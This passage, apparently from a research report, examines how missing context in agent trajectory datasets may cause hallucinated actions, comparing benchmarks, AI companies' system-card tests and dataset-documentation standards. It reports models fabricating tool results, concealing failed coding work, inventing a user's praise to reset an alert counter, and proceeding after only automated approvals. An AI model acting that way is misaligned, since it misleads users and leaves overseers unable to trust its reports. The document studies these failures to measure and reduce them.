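The model also used its history in place of the list. When the researchers scrambled its internal representation of the list, it could often still name an element it had used in an earlier step. This helps while the page stays the same, but after the page changes it could lead an agent to click a button that is no longer there.

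### What each study counts

The studies' rates have different denominators as well as different definitions:

| Study | What counts | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | An action that contradicts the instruction, history or observation | Frozen steps chosen as risky |
| *Are We There Yet?* | An invented control or a misplaced click | Failed attempts |
| *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* | An invented fact that supports the decision | All runs |
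| Liu and colleagues | A plausible but wrong final result | Runs that divided the AI judges |
| Jin and colleagues | Any of eight errors of perception or reasoning | Questions that often produce mistakes |
| Zhang, Jing and colleagues | A position given for an absent element | Requests for absent elements |
| Aghzal and colleagues | An action missing from the supplied list | All actions in 300 runs |

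Only Jin and colleagues, and separately Zhang, Jing and colleagues, tested the same models before and after a change in training. Their results, and Bu and colleagues' comparison of agents' failures with the mistakes in training sets, show that training can alter the rate of hallucination. But none of these studies removed the information behind an action from one copy of the data and left it in another, so none measured the effect of missing context.

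Several of the tests would suit that experiment, and Aghzal and colleagues' count is the easiest to use because a program can check every action. If two copies of a model each took about 2,000 actions and had rates near one third, a difference of more than about three percentage points would be unlikely by chance. The real threshold would be somewhat higher because actions in the same run are correlated.

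Counting off-list actions would still miss a blind approval, because the Approve button is on the form. MIRAGE-Bench's method is better for detecting blind approvals, because an experimenter could freeze both copies at a form with no email and count how often each approved the claim, opened the mailbox or asked the user.

Liu and colleagues' measure is the least suitable because it depends on the final result. An agent that approved every form without checking would match the manager's decision 70% of the time, and those runs would count as free of hallucination.

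## Tests that remove the image, file or tool

The most direct way to test whether a model notices missing information is to remove that information. A tester might ask about a chart without supplying it, then count how often the model answers as if it had seen one. The failure studies needed judges to decide whether an agent's input supported its action, but in these tests the tester already knows that the input lacks the needed information.

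### Charts without images

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that the company published with the model, includes a test of this kind. OpenAI took CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, removed all the images and counted the deceptive responses. A response is deceptive in OpenAI's sense if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, for example by reporting a value from an absent chart. Anthropic calls such errors input hallucinations, meaning false claims by a model about its own input. In two related tests, the models had a broken browsing tool or a coding task with an obstacle they couldn't remove:

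| Test | Deceptive responses, o3 (OpenAI's previous reasoning model) | Deceptive responses, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chart questions with no image | 87% | 9% |
| Web research with a broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for these situations by giving it tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks needed a network connection that wasn't available. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the tools, made them return error codes, or deleted important content from the user's request.

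The training tasks closely resemble the tests, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other situations. GPT-5 gained much less on AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark of questions that are underspecified, badly posed or impossible to answer. It declined to answer 53% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3.

Training on incomplete inputs evidently doesn't have to teach a model to invent things. The clerk's log and OpenAI's tasks both leave out something the model needs, but the log shows a confident click anyway, whereas OpenAI rewarded the model for admitting that something was missing. Mind2Web's "None of the above" option works the same way as OpenAI's reward. It is unclear how much of GPT-5's improvement came from these tasks, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways and OpenAI reports no version trained without them.

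OpenAI suspects that reinforcement learning caused some of the earlier deception, because a confident answer can fool a grader and earn a high reward. This is more like the login tasks that rewarded guessed passwords than like a model imitating someone who had more information.

### GPT-5.2 and the strict format

Four months later, the missing-image result got much worse. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1. It separates chart questions that demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, from those that allowed more freedom:

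| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Prompts like those that had caused deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Ordinary use | 7.7% | 1.6% |

The missing-image figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's 9% because OpenAI counted every attempt to answer in the newer test, but only responses classified as deceptive in the earlier one. A model that guessed but said it couldn't see the chart might fail the newer test and pass the earlier one.

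OpenAI attributes the increase to GPT-5.2 following instructions more strictly. When told to output only an integer, it did so instead of replying that the image was missing. This accounts for part of the increase, but GPT-5.2 also answered more often than GPT-5.1 when the format was lenient, so something else must have changed too.

The same conflict could affect agents that operate computers, because many harnesses accept only a fixed set of actions. If no action lets an agent report that something is missing, the agent has to break the format or guess. The test that asked models to locate absent icons had this flaw.

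In ordinary use, meanwhile, deception fell by almost four-fifths. OpenAI estimated this rate by using automated monitors to check the model's reasoning in large samples of real traffic for behaviour such as false reports of what a tool had returned. People presumably don't often ask about a chart they forgot to attach, so a model can have a low overall rate of deception and still handle missing input badly.

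The coding result includes some tasks with another kind of missing context, where the request didn't match the code the agent had. In these tasks, GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole missing program from scratch. OpenAI considers this arguably benign, since the model made a real attempt and didn't falsely claim success. But if the user had opened the wrong folder, asking about the mismatch would have been more useful than writing a new program.

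### OpenAI's models in 2026

The safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) no longer include the missing-image questions. OpenAI instead took users' anonymised conversations with GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. This method reflects everyday behaviour better, but it tests missing inputs only as often as users leave something out.

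A model can also ask too much, and OpenAI counted asking for unnecessary confirmation against the model. On a benchmark of health conversations, GPT-5.4 sought much less context than GPT-5.2. It was more precise when the user had already given enough information, but worse at asking when information might be missing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports another broken-tool test. OpenAI gave models tasks that normally require a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted the final messages that didn't mention this. At the highest reasoning effort, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, left it out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Sol also misrepresented its work four times as often in coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty. OpenAI ran both tests without the standing instructions against such behaviour that it includes in its own products, so users of those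 products may see lower rates.

OpenAI never released its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that the model had not met OpenAI's safety standards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

In OpenAI's testing, GPT-6.2 Astra concealed failed coding work twice as often, according to a New Stack report cited in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026). Owen points out that the comparison model is missing from the headline. If that model is GPT-6 Astra and the test is the same, GPT-6.2 Astra would still misrepresent its work only half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Either way, OpenAI's models have not improved steadily from one release to the next.

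### Anthropic's thousand prompts

Anthropic tested input hallucination more systematically for its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview. It used two sets of 500 prompts. In the first, the user asked the model to run code, read a file, execute a command or query a database, but the model had no tool to do so. In the second, the prompt was incomplete. It might mention a missing attachment, contain an unfilled template placeholder, or refer to a conversation that had never happened.

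If a request needs a tool the model lacks, an honest model should decline and explain that it doesn't have the tool. If a request depends on a missing input, such as an image or file, the model should point out what is missing and ask for it. Anthropic found that earlier models often wrote out a made-up tool call and result, as if a command had really run. Mythos Preview consistently stated that it had no such tool and offered an alternative, such as a command the user could run.

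The percentages come from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the card. For requests that needed a missing tool, they are:

| Model | Did not hallucinate | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.1% | 64.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.8% | 15.2% |

Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating on 93.8% of the 500 incomplete prompts, compared with 80.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best earlier model. Mythos Preview still hallucinated on about 31 of those prompts and about 76 of the 500 missing-tool prompts.

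The card's caption must be wrong to label the plotted figures as hallucination rates. That label would make Mythos Preview the worst of these models, but Anthropic writes in the accompanying text that it had the lowest hallucination rate on both sets. Anthropic also warns that Opus 4.6's rate is unusually high, which fits 74% but not 26%.

Opus 4.6 did badly partly because Anthropic had selected prompts on which it tended to hallucinate. This exaggerates the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, and probably explains why Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, did so much better than Opus 4.6. Comparing Mythos Preview with Haiku 4.5 is fairer, though still somewhat biased, since models from the same company may share some weaknesses. Mythos Preview's hallucination rate was less than half of Haiku 4.5's.

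### Longer sessions

Anthropic's later evidence comes from longer interactions, closer to the sessions in which Claude Opus 4.8 users reported invented tool results. The Claude Sonnet 5 system card describes hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. For the September card on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated investigations per model. Another AI model played the user and could set up tools, supply their results or restart the conversation. Some sessions used real tools, including the Claude Code harness, on isolated computers.

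A judge model scored every session for input hallucination, defined as making up or seriously misrepresenting the contents of files, tool results or earlier user messages. Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than previous models. The score can't be compared with the results of the thousand prompts because it averages over all sessions, including many with no missing input. Anthropic also acknowledges that the audit covers very long sessions less well, although it simulates the shortening of old context.

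Mythos 5.1 also did better than Opus 4.6 on a related check of training records. An automated search for clear cases where a model's final report contradicted what it had done flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1 in the same training environments. But Mythos 5.1 abstained from factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gave more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Noticing that a file is missing and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge seem to be partly separate abilities.

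In a rare failure during Anthropic's internal use, Fable 5.1 invented an input in the middle of a task and acted on it. Someone had asked the model to count consecutive alerts that had received no human response. It claimed that a user, whose name it made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. Erratic behaviour of this general kind appeared in fewer than 0.001% of the responses that Anthropic monitored.

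### When nothing points to the gap

Both companies' results suggest that developers can train models to notice missing inputs. OpenAI describes the training it used for GPT-5 but doesn't isolate its effect. Anthropic names the reduction of hallucinations as a core aim of training without identifying which changes produced the gains. Neither set of results shows that the models would notice the kinds of missing context that recordings of office work leave out, because most of the test prompts contain an obvious clue:

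| What is missing | Clue in the model's input |
|---|---|
| A chart | The question refers to the chart |
| An attachment | The user mentions the file |
| A search tool | The tool returns an error or isn't available |
| A cancelled tool result | The agent sent a command and nothing came back |
| An order number from an earlier screen | The form has a field for it |
| The manager's email | None, unless the agent knows that trips need approval |

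A model also can't answer the chart question properly without the chart, so it has to stop or invent something. The expense form looks complete, and an agent can click Approve without making any false statement about its input. To detect the gap, the agent has to use knowledge of how expense claims work to identify what the form doesn't show.

A model that always asked for the missing item would get a perfect score on these tests, because every chart question and every one of Anthropic's thousand prompts lacks something. A fairer test would include a complete version of each prompt and count unnecessary questions. GPT-5.4's results on health conversations suggest that models may reduce one kind of error, failing to ask or asking unnecessarily, while increasing the other.

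Noticing a gap doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop, either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges, and OpenAI published the findings in the model's system card. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission before certain actions (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated, so it wasn't hallucinating permission.

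A test that more closely resembles the missing window case could use real sessions. OpenAI already cuts off conversations from past coding tasks at a certain point and has a new model continue them. It could also delete one tool result or screenshot from the middle of each conversation, such as the screen with the order number, and compare the model's continuation with its continuation of the complete version.

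Such a test would need sessions from several models. Anthropic used a similar method to compare how often Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 took destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Mythos Preview took them less often in every comparison, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model had produced the first part of the session.

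## What dataset documentation says about missing observations

A researcher testing whether missing observations cause hallucinated actions has to know which observations a dataset lacks. Researchers can rarely tell from the files, because an expense form recorded without the manager's email looks just like one that never needed the email. The people who collected the data are more likely to know what is missing, so it matters what they documented.

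### The questions in a datasheet

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that every dataset come with a document like the datasheet for an electronic component. The people who make the dataset answer questions about why they created it, what it contains, and how they collected and processed it. Several of the questions bear on missing observations:

| Question, paraphrased | What an honest answer might reveal about a trajectory dataset |
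|---|---|
| Is any information missing from individual records, and why? | The software recorded one window, so the clerk's emails are missing |
| Did you observe the data directly or infer it, and did you check it? | A model wrote the reasoning after the task |
| Did you save the raw data as well as the processed version? | The full video exists, so someone could replace a badly chosen frame |
| Does the dataset rely on outside resources that may change? | It stores web addresses, and the pages have since changed |

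The first question comes with a confusing note: "This does not include intentionally removed information, but might include, e.g., redacted text." People usually redact text on purpose, so it's unclear whether a developer who blacked out a bank balance should mention that in the answer.

The question also works better for spreadsheets, where a missing value leaves an empty cell, than for trajectories. The clerk's log has no such gap where the email should be. Gebru and colleagues expect people in each field to adapt the questions. A useful addition for trajectories would be "What could the person see or know that the record leaves out?"

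"Datasheets for Datasets" also recommends reading all the questions before collecting any data. This is good advice for screen recordings, because a developer who thinks of the email in advance can record the second window, whose contents can't be recovered later.

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined public dataset repositories and found that the sections on intended uses were the most complete, while those on collection and processing were the least complete and often absent.

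### A missing-data field that authors can skip

Datasheets are written for people, but *Croissant* (2024) introduced a format that software can also read, so that search engines can find a dataset and machine-learning programs can load it. A Croissant file describes the dataset, its files, the structure of its records and how to use them in machine learning, including which records are for training. It could specify that every step has a screenshot and an action, but this wouldn't reveal what the screenshot fails to show.

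MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024), an extension for responsible AI, includes a field for missing data, `rai:dataCollectionMissingData`. It holds free text about the dataset as a whole. Other fields cover the raw data, the processing steps and any software used for annotation. One of the specification's examples, a set of satellite images of burned land, mentions missing data only in the general description of how the researchers collected the images and doesn't use the dedicated field.

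NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, began requiring some of this information in 2026, as Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*. Its hosting guidelines require authors to describe limitations, biases, sensitive information, uses, social impact, synthetic data, source datasets, and how they collected and processed the data. NeurIPS can reject submissions that omit these. The missing-data field isn't on the list, though a careful author could describe the clerk's missing emails under limitations.

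NeurIPS's online form, the *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, calls for more detail about annotation, including who or what did each part and how people and models divided the work. A full answer for AgentNet, the desktop dataset, would therefore include the fact that Claude wrote the reasoning.

Software can't do much to fill these gaps. The hosting sites that NeurIPS recommends generate only the basic fields. *Croissant Baker* (2026), a tool that writes Croissant files automatically, includes the responsible-AI fields only when the user supplies them. That is reasonable, since a program that scans a folder of screenshots can't detect an email that isn't there. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because answering the questions by hand makes people think about their choices.

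The NeurIPS hosting rules also apply only to static datasets, not executable environments, so authors might not need such a file for a simulated computer that opens on a login page without supplying a password.

### Five datasets compared

The table below covers a web dataset, a phone dataset, a desktop dataset, a merged collection with a large share of code, and a synthetic dataset. It draws on the papers that introduced them and, for Mind2Web, on the dataset card from OSU NLP Group.

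| Dataset | When the observation was captured | What lay outside the recording | What was redacted or cut | Whether instructions or reasoning came afterwards | Whether anyone checked that the action follows from the observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web (web) | Before the action | Practice before recording | Cleaning may remove the chosen element | Workers could revise the task description; no reasoning | Researchers compared actions with the description |
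| AndroidControl (phone) | After each action, ready for the next | Invented personas, with no field for them in the data | Nothing private entered; some steps dropped in the team's own training | No: people wrote the task first and described each step before taking it | Not stated |
| AgentNet (desktop) | Before the action; for clicks, before the pointer moved | Not stated | Reviewers reject tasks with private information | Yes: a model refined the task and wrote the reasoning | A model checked each step, with the next screen in view |
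| Agent Data Protocol collection (code, tools and web) | Only the order of actions and results | Not stated | Not stated for individual results | Keeps existing reasoning; when it was written is not stated | Automatic checks of format |
| Synatra (synthetic) | No real screen; a model wrote the page or the history | No recording of a person | A tag marking the right element | Yes: a model wrote them | A filter checked that the target was on the page |

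The documentation covers timing best and what lay outside the recording worst. Developers need to know the timing to build a dataset, but they can build and sell one without asking what was on the annotator's phone. In the third column, only the entries for Mind2Web and AndroidControl mention something missing from the data, and both come from descriptions of the collection method rather than from a list of gaps.

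The Mind2Web card has the most useful warning about a gap. It says the list of correct elements for a step may be empty because cleaning sometimes removes the element the worker chose, but the original page code always contains it. Readers can then restore the element or leave the step out. p(doom)'s notes on the file changes its coding recorder missed are similarly helpful.

The last column covers several checks. Deng and colleagues checked that the task description accounted for every action, and discarded 61 of 2,411 tasks after reviewing them. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) describes a later version of the data with screenshots, for which people also confirmed that the pages displayed correctly and the relevant elements were visible. If the task was "Reject the travel claim", the clerk's log would pass both checks, because the description accounts for her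 click and the Reject button is visible, but neither check would reveal why she rejected the claim.

AndroidControl's method could be adapted to find such reasons. Li and colleagues had annotators type a short description before each action, as if instructing someone else. The same prompt could include the question "Are you using anything that isn't on this screen?" The dataset has roughly 84,000 steps, so an extra two seconds per step would have added about 47 hours of work, spread over 20 annotators and a year. People wouldn't always notice what they relied on, but a clerk who had just checked her inbox probably would.

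### Reasoning written by a model that knew the answer

Documentation of added reasoning needs to cover both when it was written and what its author could see. When Claude wrote the reasoning for AgentNet, Wang and colleagues gave it the recorded action, a red marker on the spot where the person clicked and an enlarged image of that area. The marker makes it easier to describe the right button, but it also spared Claude the task of finding the button, which an agent trained on this reasoning has to do.

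*GUIOdyssey*, a phone dataset, documents a similar process. GPT-4o received the overall task, the screenshot, the recorded action and, for clicks, a second image with a box around the target. It then described the screen and gave a reason for the action.

In one published example, the recorded action is to type "New York City, USA itinerary" into a search bar, but GPT-4o describes the screen as showing the user already typing that phrase. The software may have taken the screenshot partway through the typing, or GPT-4o may have copied the phrase from the action when it wasn't on the screen yet. In the second case, the description is a hallucination, and a model trained on it would learn to describe text before it appears. A note on when the software takes each screenshot would help distinguish the two cases.

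Added reasoning can still be useful. Training on GPT-4o's reasons raised the share of tasks that *GUIOdyssey*'s own agent completed from 4.76% to 6.07%, and adding screen descriptions and summaries of earlier steps raised it to 6.44%. These scores are low and measure completed tasks, not whether the reasons were true. If developers kept the added text in a separate field and noted what the model that wrote it had seen, others could train with and without it.

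### What survives a merger

Information about a dataset's origins is easy to lose when someone combines it with others. Song and colleagues converted 13 datasets into the Agent Data Protocol, or ADP, producing about 1.3 million trajectories. This is what its fields can hold:

| In the original data | In ADP |
|---|---|
| Page code, address and accessibility tree | A field for each |
| Screenshot | An optional field |
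| Program output or user message | Text, labelled as coming from the environment or the user |
| Reasoning | An optional description, with no field for who wrote it or when |
| Time of capture | No field of its own |
| Video and sound | No field of their own |

A general-purpose `details` dictionary could hold the rest, but only if the converter's author uses it. It is empty in Song and colleagues' worked example. One of their principles is that ADP should lose no critical information, which is hard to guarantee without knowing what later researchers will need. For example, the time of capture is very important for finding out whether a menu was open, even though it doesn't matter for training a coding agent.

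Conversion can also recover information. In the worked example, a user asks for a Python script that calculates statistics. The original file labels the script's output as a user message, and ADP correctly relabels it as coming from the environment. A model trained on the converted data has a better chance of learning to distinguish user messages from program output.

In the same example, the script reports a correlation of 3.87, which is impossible because a correlation can't be greater than 1. The converted trajectory then ends with a message that the code ran successfully. Nothing is missing from the agent's input, but its final action doesn't account for the impossible value. This trajectory could still pass the automatic checks, which cover matters such as the format of tool calls and whether the conversation ends properly.

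Another check sets an 80% threshold for the share of tool calls that come with a written thought. Synatra scores 99.9% and Mind2Web 0%. High coverage doesn't show that the thoughts are true, though Song and colleagues treat it as a sign of a well-documented dataset. Synatra's thoughts come from a model that also invented pages, while Mind2Web contains real people's actions on real pages. A strict threshold could encourage developers to add invented reasons to human recordings.

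Merging still has clear benefits. When Song and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 30,000 examples from the merged data, it solved 16.6% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 11.0% after training on about as many examples from SWE-smith alone. The conversion code for all 13 datasets is roughly 4,900 lines, so adding a field for the source of the reasoning would take little work, provided the original documentation identifies that source.

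Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, a newer format for agent logs, fills some of these gaps. It has timestamps, a separate field for reasoning, and identifiers that link each tool result to its call. In Harbor's example, an agent looks up Alphabet's share price, gets a price of $185.35 and reports it. The validator checks that each result refers to a real call, but its listed checks don't include whether every call has a result. If someone deleted the search result, the file would probably still pass validation, and the agent would appear to have made up the price. A simple check could flag every tool call without a result.

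### Privacy changes what is on the screen

Developers often have a good reason to leave information out. A recording of real work may include a colleague's salary or a customer's medical details, and they may never have agreed to share them. *GUIOdyssey* uses temporary accounts and invented user names, with no real personal information, so it doesn't need masks that would hide the reason for a click.

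But a temporary account, unlike a real one, may have no old orders, saved addresses or messages from friends. In the New York example, the search history lists itineraries for Venice and Tokyo, probably left by earlier recording tasks. An agent trained on such accounts gets little practice at tasks where it would need to look something up instead of guessing, such as finding one message among thousands or choosing between two contacts with the same name.

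Invented details, such as the made-up addresses in AndroidControl's personas, can also be missing from the context. Developers could easily fix this by publishing the persona with the task, since a made-up address isn't private.

AgentNet recorded real work on annotators' own computers, so its screens look more like those an agent will see in use. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that asking for informed consent skews the sample, because some people decline once they understand the risks. They probably include many who handle confidential records, such as our accounts clerk. The data would then have few examples of work in which a private message decides the outcome.

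Workplace logging adds gaps when employees can pause it, as Meta's employees could. If a clerk paused it to read a sensitive email, the log would resume with her decision but not the reason for it. The developer could record the pause without recording the email, and use that record to exclude the next few steps from training.

### What AI companies disclose

The companies that build the leading agents publish much less about their data than academic teams do. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 lists data sources only in broad terms, so readers can't tell whether the company's private datasets include recordings of office work, let alone what those recordings left out.

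European law requires somewhat more. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. The template covers both pretraining and later training, with sections on public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. It is meant to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest while protecting trade secrets. A company could complete the template properly by reporting that it had licensed private data and generated synthetic data, without describing any trajectories.

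Developers have disclosed more when they had a particular result to explain. Anthropic's September 2026 system card describes the training tasks that opened on a login page without a password, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5 describes tasks from which it had deliberately removed tools or content. Both accounts identify what the model lacked and what it was rewarded for doing, information that a study of hallucinated actions needs. But they cover cases the companies noticed and chose to discuss, so they can't show how common such gaps are.

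### What better documentation would cost

The strongest reason to document missing context is that it would make the problem testable. If datasets flagged the steps where a person relied on something off screen, developers could leave those steps out of the loss, train the model to ask a question at those steps, or compare models trained with and without them. Researchers currently have to infer the gaps from stale screenshots and missing targets, which also have other causes.

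Gebru and colleagues note that documentation takes time and carries the legal risk of exposing proprietary information. Documenting trajectories also puts privacy at risk. A note that the clerk "rejected the claim after reading a message about a disciplinary case" would disclose what the redaction was supposed to hide. A label such as "used a private message" would usually be enough for training.

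Checking every record can also cost more than making it. Ou and colleagues put the cost of a Synatra demonstration at 3.1 cents, about 3% of the cost of a human one. Paying a reviewer $15 an hour to spend a minute on each one would add 25 cents, or eight times the original cost. This would remove much of the reason for using synthetic data.

Checking a random sample of 200 steps would cost only $50 at the same rate. If reviewers found that 20 of them (10%) relied on something missing from the stored observation, the true share would probably be between about 6% and 14%. That estimate is precise enough to show whether a dataset has a serious problem, but reviewers would miss cases like the expense form, where nothing looks wrong. Only the clerk could identify those, so developers would have to ask her while she still remembered the email.
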